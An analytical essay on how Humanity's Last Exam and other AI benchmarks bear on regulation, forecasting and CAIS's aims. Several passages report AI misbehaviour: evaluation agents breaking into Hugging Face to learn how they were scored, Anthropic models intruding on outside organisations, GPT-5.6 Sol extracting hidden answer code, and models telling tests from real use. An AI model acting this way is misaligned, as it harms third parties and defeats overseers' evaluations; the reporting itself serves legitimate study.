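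Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Neither the article nor the definition names a benchmark or a score. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of words or word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after training on about 8.3 trillion words or fragments.

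The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model", the number of users, the size of the training data and how autonomously the model can act. The Commission could weigh an HLE result, and a company could cite low scores to argue that a model above the threshold isn't dangerous. In both cases the score would be one consideration among several, and the Act doesn't set a score that would decide the matter.

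The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to its capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, yet outperforms it on a range of benchmarks. The report also estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. At a factor of three, a model that needs $10^{25}$ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$, well below the European threshold.

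Legislators have nevertheless had good practical reasons to prefer training compute. A company can calculate it before training begins, while a benchmark needs a finished model. The company also can't reduce it without training a smaller model or finding a more efficient method. An exam score is much easier to lower. Suppose a law imposed duties on every model that scored above 55% on HLE. Refusals may already have kept Claude Fable 5 below that line, and a company that wanted to stay below it could have its model refuse a few more questions. The company could also dispute the official answers, or argue about whether the law meant the original exam, HLE-Diamond or the version that CAIS keeps updating.

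Companies can voluntarily use the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, but leaves the measurements to them. Companies can use benchmarks as evidence, along with attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of how much the model helps people do harm.

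The code attaches one direct consequence to benchmark scores. A company may do less work on a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, and one condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. This comparison involves no fixed pass mark. HLE is unlikely to be chosen as a relevant benchmark, because the risks that every signatory must consider are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

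American state laws also use the amount of computing used in training to decide which models they cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The law doesn't require any particular test. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses computing in a similar way. Both laws require companies to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

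California's SB 53 can indirectly give a benchmark legal force. A large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a civil penalty of up to a million dollars. If a company's framework said it would delay any model scoring above some level on a hacking test, the state could enforce that threshold even though no legislator chose it.

### What moved decisions in 2026

The evidence that mattered most in 2026 concerned cyberattacks. UK AISI tests whether models can break into simulated networks called cyber ranges, one of which, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, another Moonshot AI model, on this range and on developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the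 most recent leading models on these tests.

The evaluation was useful because governments might have had only days to act. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July, after which nobody could recall it. Officials could weigh the result, which was fairly reassuring, and no government is known to have tried to stop the release.

A range also measures whether a model can complete a whole attack, which an exam average can hide. Suppose an attack has ten independent stages and a model must complete them all. If it succeeds at each stage 90% of the time, it completes the attack 35% of the time. At 98% per stage, it completes the attack 82% of the time. The average score on an exam that graded each stage separately would rise by 8 percentage points, while the chance of a successful break-in would more than double.

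In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version of that framework, one way for a model to count as Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. This judgement did trigger a restriction, but a company made the judgement, wrote the rule and chose the restriction.

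Real break-ins then prompted action that no capability score had. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cyber evaluation, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, found in a brief investigation the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

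Lawmakers have shown no comparable interest in exam results. An HLE score is easy to quote at a legislative hearing because it is a single number with a memorable name, but there is no publicly known hearing where legislators based a bill or a vote on one. Witnesses at the New York City Council's October 2026 hearing on AI risk included people from the leading AI companies and recent former employees.

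The federal response was weaker than the incidents might suggest. In late September, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies agreed on voluntary standards, under which independent auditors would check whether AI systems work as their designers intend. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their systems don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That wording closely matches the summer's break-ins. But Trump had dismissed the concerns about AI as the work of "negative forces", so it is hard to tell how much the agreement came from the incidents persuading him and how much from the companies wanting a public commitment for their own reasons.

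Officials can interpret these kinds of evidence more easily than an academic exam score. They don't have to work out what the ability to break into a company's network might be used for, but when a model's HLE score rises from 46% to 55%, they have to guess whether the extra answers concern anything dangerous. The exam makes this harder because its organisers banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction. They had a good reason, since they were going to publish the questions, but the ban means that HLE leaves out much of what its government readers are responsible for. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the renamed American evaluator is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" when it examines threats to national security.

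A hacking result also suggests what to do next. A company can restrict access to the model, and the owners of vulnerable systems can repair them. A break-in has a victim, a date and a company to question, and laws already cover unauthorised access to computers. A nine-point rise on HLE is only a reason to look more closely, probably with a different test.

Cyber evidence has its own weaknesses. A simulated network may lack the staff who would notice an intruder in a real one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Incidents are a worse source of warning, because they provide evidence only after the damage is done and can't be repeated on the next model for comparison. HLE scores had been rising for a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face. An official who followed them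 would have known that models were improving quickly, but not that hundreds of agents might break into another company during a test.

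## What forecasters do with capability scores

Officials mostly read a benchmark score to learn what today's models can do, while forecasters want to know what models will do next year or in ten years. Forecasters therefore need more than one reliable result. They need a series of scores long enough to show a trend, on a fixed scale, so that 40% means the same in 2025 and 2027. They should also know the highest score a perfect model could get, because progress has to slow down near it. And some score should correspond to an event that matters, such as companies handing a kind of work over to AI.

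HLE meets the first requirement if a forecaster sticks to one series of scores. The makers' leaderboard has kept the same questions and the same ban on tools since April 2025, but people easily confuse its scores with those from other series. Zoom reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give the wrong figure when asked for the record score.

The series is short because it began in January 2025. Testing older models can't extend it far back, because the difficulty filter pushed 2024 models' scores towards zero. By comparison, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models from 2019 onwards. The highest possible score is also uncertain, though answer-key errors probably put it between 75% and 85%.

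HLE does worst on the last requirement. Nobody has shown that a score of 60% or 80% comes shortly before any particular development, so people supply their own interpretations. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, a market where people bet mostly play money, one trader called any score above 30% "honestly scary territory" that would prompt a serious rethink about artificial general intelligence. The best score passed 30% within about a year of HLE's launch.

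### The makers' own forecast

When Phan and colleagues published the exam, they called it "plausible" that models could exceed 50% by the end of 2025, but no model did so on their own leaderboards. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) records that the highest score on CAIS's dashboard was still 38.3%, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 2 February 2026. Later that month, Scale AI's leaderboard listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 45.9%. The best score passed 50% some time between late May and November 2026, roughly five to eleven months late.

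Developers often allow tools in their own runs, which give a different result. AI Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists 51% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, eight weeks before the deadline. The entry doesn't record the test conditions, but the model almost certainly had tools, because its successor, Kimi K2.5, scored only 24.4% without them on the exam makers' leaderboard.

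A forecaster can't convert a score with tools into a score without tools by subtracting a fixed amount, because the difference varies by model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.7% with tools and 44.3% without, a difference of 14 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the scores were 51.4% and 46.4%, a difference of 5 points.

It is also hard to say how wrong the makers were, even judging by their own leaderboard, because "plausible" could mean a probability of 20% or 70%, and a miss counts much more heavily against a 70% forecast.

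### Extending the trend

Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because a straight line eventually passes 100%. HLE's top score rose from 8.0% for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, to 46.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which Google released about 14 months later. At that rate of 2.7 points a month, the score would pass 100% in less than 20 more months. Forecasters therefore often use odds instead. A model that scores 80% gets four questions right for each one it gets wrong, so its odds are 4. If the odds grow by the same factor every month, their logarithm (the log-odds) rises in a straight line, while the percentage follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without passing it.

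The odds for o1 were 8.0/92.0, or 0.087. For Gemini they were 46.4/53.6, or 0.866, so the odds grew about tenfold in 14 months. To reach 80% they have to grow by another factor of 4.6, which at the same rate takes

$$t = 14 \times \frac{\ln(4/0.866)}{\ln(0.866/0.087)} \approx 14 \times \frac{1.53}{2.30} \approx 9.3 \text{ months}.$$

This assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If answer-key errors limit it to 85%, the odds should compare the points a model has with the points it could still gain. For a score $s$ and a ceiling $c$, that is $s/(c-s)$. At 80%, only 5 points remain, so the odds are 16 instead of 4.

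| | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds at 8.0% | 0.087 | 0.104 |
| Odds at 46.4% | 0.866 | 1.20 |
| Odds at 80% | 4 | 16 |
| Months from 46.4% to 80% | 9.3 | 14.8 |
| Predicted score nine months after 46.4% | 79% | 73% |

The two curves pass through the same two scores, but they reach 80% more than five months apart. With a ceiling of 75%, the score would never reach 80%. A forecaster can't tell from two points which ceiling is right. Nor can they tell whether the trend is a straight line, because a straight line fits any two points.

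A third score helps to check the trend. With a ceiling of 100%, the line between o1's and Gemini's scores gives 24% for August 2025, when Scale AI's leaderboard listed GPT-5 at 25.3%. Someone who checked this in February 2026 would have had some reason to trust the trend and expect a score in the seventies by November.

The best score in November was 54.8%, which both curves had reached by about the end of April. With a ceiling of 100%, the odds grew by only 40% in those nine months, whereas on the trend they would have grown more than fourfold. A lower ceiling alone can't explain this, because it would have to be about 56% to put the November score on the same line as the first two, and the audits of the answer key don't suggest that nearly half of it is wrong.

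Part of the shortfall may come from the leaderboard, since the exam's makers don't test every new model. The exam itself could also have contributed, because the S-shaped curve depends on the questions' difficulties being spread out fairly smoothly. If many questions were only slightly too hard for the models of 2024 and most of the others are far harder, scores would rise quickly and then stall, even if models kept improving at a steady rate. Nobody knew how the difficulties were distributed when the exam came out, and two early scores give no information about it.

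Sampling error matters less, except when scores are near zero. GPT-4o's score of 2.7% has a margin of 0.6 points either way. In log-odds, the width of that range equals about three months of progress at the 2025 rate. Gemini's score has a margin of 2 points either way, but the width of its range equals only one month of progress.

### What the forecasting platforms expected

In March 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus asked its users to predict the best score an AI would get on the full exam before 2026. *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) showed a median of 64.6% from 14 people, with the middle half of the combined forecast between 50.6% and 75.1%. With 24 forecasters, Metaculus showed 55.4%. It later showed 50.1% from 60 forecasters, displayed beside a question about MMLU, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022).

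Forecasts for 2026 came from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and from Kalshi, a market where people trade contracts on future events. Octagon's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* (2026) reproduces Kalshi's prices from May, which traders read as probabilities. The outcomes in the table are the scores of models tested without tools, taken from the exam makers' leaderboards.

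| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, at launch | Above 50% "plausible" by end of 2025 | About 38% |
| Metaculus, 14 forecasters | Median of 64.6% by end of 2025 | About 38% |
| Metaculus, 60 forecasters | Median of 50.1% by end of 2025 | About 38% |
| Manifold, during 2025 | 57% chance of 50% or more by end of 2025 | About 38% |
| Good Judgment Open, February 2026 | 66% chance of 55% or more on 18 December 2026 | 54.8% in November |
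| Kalshi, May 2026 | 87% chance of 50% or more in 2026, 56% chance of 60% or more | 54.8% in November |

All four forecasts of the 2025 score were too high, judging by the exam makers' leaderboards. This is weaker evidence of bias than four independent errors would be, because the forecasters were predicting the same number and could read one another's forecasts. Manifold's traders also gave a 13% chance that the score would fall between 30% and 40%, as it did. Outcomes that good forecasters give a 13% chance should happen about one time in eight.

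How accurate the forecast looks depends as much on the rule about tools as on the forecasters' skill. The final Metaculus median of 50.1% was almost exactly right if tool-assisted scores count, since Kimi K2 Thinking had 51%, but 12 points too high if only the exam makers' leaderboard counts. Traders on Manifold asked whether a model could use web search, and what would happen if a developer trained one on the published questions. The person running the market decided to resolve it using Scale AI's leaderboard and left it to Scale to exclude any model that had obviously memorised the exam.

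Few people made the forecasts for 2026. A day before the Good Judgment Open forecast in the table, each of the seven possible answers had a probability of 14.29%, so the forecast probably reflects the first one or two participants. On Kalshi, traders had spent only $17.32 on the contract for a score of at least 60%. The last prices were also inconsistent, since they implied a 7% chance of a score of at least 90% but only a 6% chance of at least 85%, and any score of at least 90% is also at least 85%.

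Both questions are still open, and the best score, 54.8%, is just below a boundary at 55%. Both will resolve according to CAIS's dashboard, which doesn't exactly match Scale's leaderboard. For example, CAIS's dashboard lists Gemini 3 Pro at 38.3%, and Scale has no entry with that score. A small difference in how the two boards ran or graded the leading model could raise its score to 55%.

These questions are only about the exam. Someone who knew that the best score would be 55% at the end of 2026 would still have to work out separately what a model with that score could do in a laboratory or an office.

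### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's answer to saturation is to stop depending on any single test. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* has HLE among them. The method resembles CAISI's, but Epoch works with whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

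$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI value) and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but it also saturates sooner.

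An example shows how this makes a long series out of short ones. An easy test has a difficulty of 120, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1.

| Model's capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

The easy test barely distinguishes the two stronger models. But because the models took both tests, Epoch can estimate how much harder the second test is and use that test to measure later models on the same scale. In practice, Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from results for 264 models. No one has to decide in advance how hard a benchmark is, and the index has no maximum. Epoch set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

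Before fitting the curve, Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, a score of 70% becomes 60%, because the model has covered 45 of the 75 points between guessing and a perfect score. If a benchmark has a known error rate, Epoch also treats the highest achievable score as 100%. Epoch mentions FrontierMath as an example but gives no error rate for HLE, so it isn't clear whether the index corrects for HLE's faulty answers.

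An ECI value means nothing by itself, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and it is tied less closely to real events than an HLE score is to exam questions. The useful information is in the rate of change. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Neither rate suggests that AI progress as a whole slowed as much as HLE's top score did in 2026, which makes it more likely that the exam or its leaderboard caused most of the slowdown.

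*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which developed the method, proposed using it to detect sudden accelerations, such as one that AI might cause by automating AI research. METR did something similar in a study of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark index Anthropic uses, capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considered the figure very uncertain.

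The result depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by the old rate of growth. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive than it was. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

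The index also has the flaws of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of freely downloadable models do this more than other developers. Index values for old models can change slightly when Epoch adds new tests, so forecasters should save a copy of the data with each forecast.

### Measuring the length of tasks

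METR's time horizon has a unit that people outside AI can understand. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve to the models' results. If a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

then $h$ is its 50% time horizon, because $p$ is one half when $t = h$. The number $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls on longer tasks. With $h$ at four hours and $\beta$ at 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. (A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, since it may finish much faster than a person.)

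Horizons have no fixed maximum, but METR can measure them only with the tasks it has. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The following month, METR called even the larger set "nearly saturated" in a progress report. As models fail fewer tasks, estimates of their horizons depend more on statistical modelling. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for earlier models less.

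Cheating caused a different problem in June, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon varied greatly depending on whether METR counted such runs as successes, failures or no result. An exam such as HLE offers fewer opportunities for this kind of cheating, because the model only has to give an answer.

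METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work requiring judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Such tasks are closer to what a researcher does, but people have to grade them, which makes it harder to build a long and consistent series of scores.

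Epoch noticed that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling about every 4.3 months, which is close to the recent pace of about four months and faster than METR's original estimate of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. The index is a weak basis for extending the horizon beyond METR's tasks, because both measures rely mostly on tasks with clear answers. METR's horizons are also one of the index's 59 benchmarks, so the two measures aren't fully independent.

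In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that such extrapolations greatly overestimate how long a task AI can complete in real research. OpenAI reported that its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, was therefore probably no more than about three hours on this work. Months earlier, other models had nearly exhausted a METR task set that included 31 tasks of eight hours or longer.

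The same figures fit METR's growth rate better than its levels. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By autumn they had a higher success rate on tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven or eight months. Naam finds much slower growth from June to October when he requires 80% success, which is closer to what an employer would want. Staff may also have given the agents different work as the models improved, and success varied widely with the kind of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

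## Did the intended audience move from researchers to policymakers?

The claim that CAIS changed its audience has three parts: its earlier benchmarks were for academic researchers, HLE is for policymakers, and informing policymakers replaced steering researchers. Each part could describe what the makers intended but not what happened.

### Who the earlier benchmarks addressed

The best-known benchmarks behind the claim, ImageNet-C, MMLU and MATH, aren't strictly CAIS's, because Hendrycks worked on them before CAIS existed. However, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, CAIS's call for exam questions, describes MMLU as "developed by CAIS".

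These benchmarks addressed researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues never mention policymakers in the abstract or introduction of the MMLU paper. They hoped the test would be "an enduring and informative goalpost", which is a target for people who build models.

Hendrycks was still recruiting researchers after he founded CAIS. In his workshop talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) called the presentation "largely an invitation for people to take up further work". One problem he suggested was proxy gaming, in which an AI system exploits flaws in the measure its designers use to judge it.

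Hendrycks described a way to study proxy gaming without paying people to grade anything. Researchers treat one scoring model as the gold standard and use its judgements to train a second, less reliable model as the proxy. They then train an AI system to score well on the second model. If the proxy's scores keep rising while the gold standard's scores fall, the system is gaming the proxy. Hendrycks said his group was building benchmarks for this problem so that others could work on it, which is a direct way of steering researchers. But his listeners weren't all academics. He mentioned work by people "here at Brain", then one of Google's AI laboratories.

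A year later CAIS and Scale AI made a benchmark meant both to steer researchers and to inform policymakers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The questions cover material close to the dangerous knowledge, because publishing the knowledge itself would help attackers. A model's score indicates how much of the dangerous knowledge it has, which matters to the governments and companies that were designing tests for the same risks.

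WMDP also gave researchers the task of unlearning, which means removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model and leaving the rest intact. Li and colleagues supplied an initial method that disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text and keeps that activity close to the original on harmless text. The method greatly reduced scores on WMDP and mostly preserved scores on MMLU.

The current abstract of the WMDP paper opens with the White House's AI Action Plan of 2025. It must therefore be a revision made after the benchmark's release in March 2024, so it doesn't show how prominent policy was at first. But CAIS was clearly using benchmarks both to measure models and to steer researchers before HLE.

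### What HLE's makers said

Hendrycks traces the exam to a conversation with Elon Musk. He told the New York Times that Musk looked at MMLU's questions, called them "undergrad level" and wanted "things that a world-class expert could do" (quoted in McKenna, 2025, *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*).

Hendrycks advises Musk's company xAI, so the request for a harder exam came from a developer. Developers need hard questions to tell whether their next model is better than their last. But Musk's request explains only why the exam is difficult. Hendrycks could have taken the idea from Musk and still written the paper for different readers.

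The September 2024 call for questions presented the exam as a way to measure how close AI was to expert level. It came closest to a political purpose when it said that humanity must keep "a good understanding of the capabilities of AI systems". It doesn't mention policymakers, but this means little, because CAIS was recruiting chemists and classicists, who mainly needed to know the rules and the prizes. Deccan Herald's *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* (2024) quotes Alexandr Wang as saying that "we desperately need harder tests" to measure AI's rapid progress, a reason that would have suited any audience.

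Policymakers appear in the paper four months later. In the abstract from when the exam had 3,000 questions, Phan and colleagues already said they released it "to inform research and policymaking", so they didn't add this aim for publication in *Nature*. In the introduction they say that precise measurement is essential for "research, governance, and the broader public", and in the closing paragraph they offer HLE as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers. All three passages mention policymakers alongside researchers or scientists, who come first each time.

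The main text of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* expresses a general hope for better-informed discussion, but it gives no guidance on what a score of 30% or 60% implies for regulation. Only an official would need such guidance, so including it would be stronger evidence of a shift in audience than a sentence about policy, which is easy to add to a technical paper.

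The revisions for *Nature* also make it less plausible that the intended audience moved away from researchers. The published version kept the references to policy and added the aim of steering researchers toward open-ended benchmarks. Its advice about computational efficiency rests on the finding that accuracy on HLE rose with the amount of text a model produced while reasoning, up to about 16,000 word fragments, and then fell. That finding is useful to people who train models, but officials can do little with it.

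### What the design suggests

CAIS had published rules for benchmarks meant to mobilise researchers, so comparing HLE's design with those rules is one way to check what its makers wrote. MMLU is a good comparison because it was also a broad academic exam, and its makers addressed researchers.

| Rule in *Devising ML Metrics* | MMLU | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few thousand test questions | 14,079 | 2,500 |
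| One headline number | Accuracy | Accuracy, with calibration error beside it |
| Low scores at release | 48.9% at best | 8.0% for the best model on the full set |
| Human performance for comparison | 34.5% for crowd workers, about 89.8% for experts | None |
| A new method that raises the score | Extra training that helped slightly in law | None |
| Few kinds of input | Text | Text, with images in 14% of questions |
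| Material from the internet where possible | Free practice papers and similar sources | Original questions, with $500,000 in prizes |

A feature of a benchmark is evidence of its intended audience only if people designing for that audience would choose it more often than other designers would. The rules HLE follows don't pass this test, because researchers, officials, journalists and companies announcing a new model all like a single score with plenty of room to rise.

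The most suggestive departure is the lack of a method, since Phan and colleagues only tested existing models. Suppose that 60% of teams who want to mobilise researchers include a working method, compared with 20% of other teams. The other teams are then twice as likely to leave one out (80% compared with 40%), so a reader who began with even odds should now think it 67% likely that Humanity's Last Exam had another purpose. That is a modest change, and the other purpose could as easily be helping developers or impressing the public as informing policymakers. MMLU also offered little method, and it was clearly written for researchers.

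The other departures have simpler explanations. HLE's makers revised the questions to remove faults, and frequent changes are at least as inconvenient for an official following a trend as for a researcher. They paid for original questions because models had learned so much from the internet that free practice papers had become too easy for them. The budget is weak evidence because the essay warns against spending "millions of dollars", several times HLE's prize fund, and because WMDP, which was partly for researchers, also cost more than $200,000.

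HLE has no human score, which counts against the idea that its makers designed it mainly for policymakers. The Center for AI Safety recommends reporting human performance because it "helps orient people trying to understand the benchmark". An official needs that score to judge whether models have reached expert level, while a researcher can compare two methods without it. If Phan and colleagues had designed HLE around policymakers' needs, they would probably have tested specialists in at least a few subjects.

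### CAIS's other work from 2023 on

The publication list in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research* shows that CAIS did not stop making safety benchmarks around the time of HLE. This suggests that informing policymakers did not replace steering researchers. The table gives a selection from that list, with a description of what each work does in the third column.

| Date | Work | What it does |
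|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | MACHIAVELLI | Tests for harm and power-seeking in text games |
| June 2023 | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Explains four kinds of risk and ways to reduce them |
| February 2024 | HarmBench | Tests whether models refuse harmful requests under attack |
| March 2024 | WMDP | Measures hazardous knowledge and sets the unlearning task |
| January 2025 | HLE | Tests expert-level academic ability |
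| March 2025 | MASK | Tests whether models lie under pressure |
| March 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Proposes a national security strategy for states |
| October 2025 | Remote Labor Index | Measures how far AI can automate remote work |
| May 2026 | *AI Deterrence by Betrayal* | Examines the threat of rivals turning AI agents against their owners |
| September 2026 | CheatBench | Measures how often AI agents cheat to raise their scores |

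The list dates both MASK and *Superintelligence Strategy* to 5 March 2025, about six weeks after HLE. MASK is the kind of benchmark that *Devising ML Metrics* recommends. It separates honesty (whether a model says what it believes) from accuracy (whether its beliefs are right). The paper found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and showed that simple methods could improve honesty. Researchers could try to improve on those methods.

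*Superintelligence Strategy* is for governments. Hendrycks wrote it with Alexandr Wang and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They propose that states limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, strengthen their own economies and militaries with AI, and deter one another through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that tried to gain decisive power through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and Wang were also senior authors of the HLE paper, so at least two people behind the exam were thinking about government policy when it came out.

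Hendrycks was interested in policy long before HLE. He co-wrote recommendations to NIST in February 2022, the same year he and Woodside published their case for steering researchers. CAIS's statement on extinction risk followed in May 2023. Policy probably took up more of his time after that, and Woodside now works at an AI policy think tank in Washington, but neither shows that the purpose of CAIS's benchmarks changed.

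CAIS's list does show one change, as the organisation began to publish tests of general ability alongside its tests of safety. HLE is the first work on the list labelled a "Capability Benchmark", because the list leaves out MMLU and MATH. CAIS gave the same label to EnigmaEval, a puzzle benchmark, in February 2025 and to the Remote Labor Index in October.

CAIS's position on capabilities research makes it more likely that HLE's main purpose was to inform. In his 2023 talk, Hendrycks said that safety researchers "shouldn't be in the business" of improving general capabilities such as reasoning, and CAIS still rules out safety research that works by making models more capable. If CAIS had wanted researchers to compete over HLE, it would have been encouraging the work it told them to avoid. Using the scores to show other people how fast models are improving fits its rules better.

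### Developers, the public and academics without computers

Developers have made the most visible use of HLE. Less than three weeks after HLE's launch, OpenAI was promoting a score of 26.6% for deep research, an AI agent that searches the web and writes reports. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* records that by mid-2025, OpenAI and Google had featured HLE in model reports and Scale AI was listing it first among the leaderboards on its website.

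In July 2025 xAI announced that Grok 4 had scored 44.4% on the exam, according to *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, a post by one of the exam's contributors on the blog Economist Writing Every Day. Grok 4 scored only about 25% when the exam's makers tested it without tools, systems-analysis.ru reports. The higher score almost certainly came from a more generous test setup. A developer launching a model wants to publish the most impressive score, but a policymaker would find a score that allows fair comparison more useful.

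Developers may also have been part of the intended audience. Musk asked for the harder questions, Scale AI sells services to the companies whose models the exam tests, and the advice about efficient computing is for people who build models. Phan and colleagues don't name developers among the readers they want to inform, but "research" could cover them, since AI companies employ many researchers. The stated aims don't include selling models, so launch tables are better evidence of how companies use HLE than of its intended purpose.

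The public is arguably part of the intended audience too. Phan and colleagues mention the public in their introduction, and the name "Humanity's Last Exam" suits a general audience better than specialists. The Star's *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times column, offered readers "a new reason to be nervous about artificial intelligence". Texas A&M University's *Don’t Panic* (2026) reassured readers that the "apocalyptic name" wasn't a prediction of human irrelevance.

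Hendrycks also gave newspaper readers a simple way to interpret the results. McKenna reported him saying that once models scored above 50%, it would be safe to say they had matched humans on this kind of question. Investors were paying attention too. In February 2025, Frank Downing of the investment firm ARK Invest predicted that models could saturate the exam within 12 months, which he equated with "surpassing expert-level technical knowledge". Neither the 50% mark nor Downing's conclusion is based on a measurement of how experts score.

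Another explanation is that university groups can't easily train models that compete with the largest companies' models, so an organisation that wants to influence AI might look for readers with more power than academics. In 2020 academics could still compete on MMLU. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, scored 48.9%, while GPT-3, which was 16 times larger, scored 43.9%. Every model in the main results of the HLE paper came from a company.

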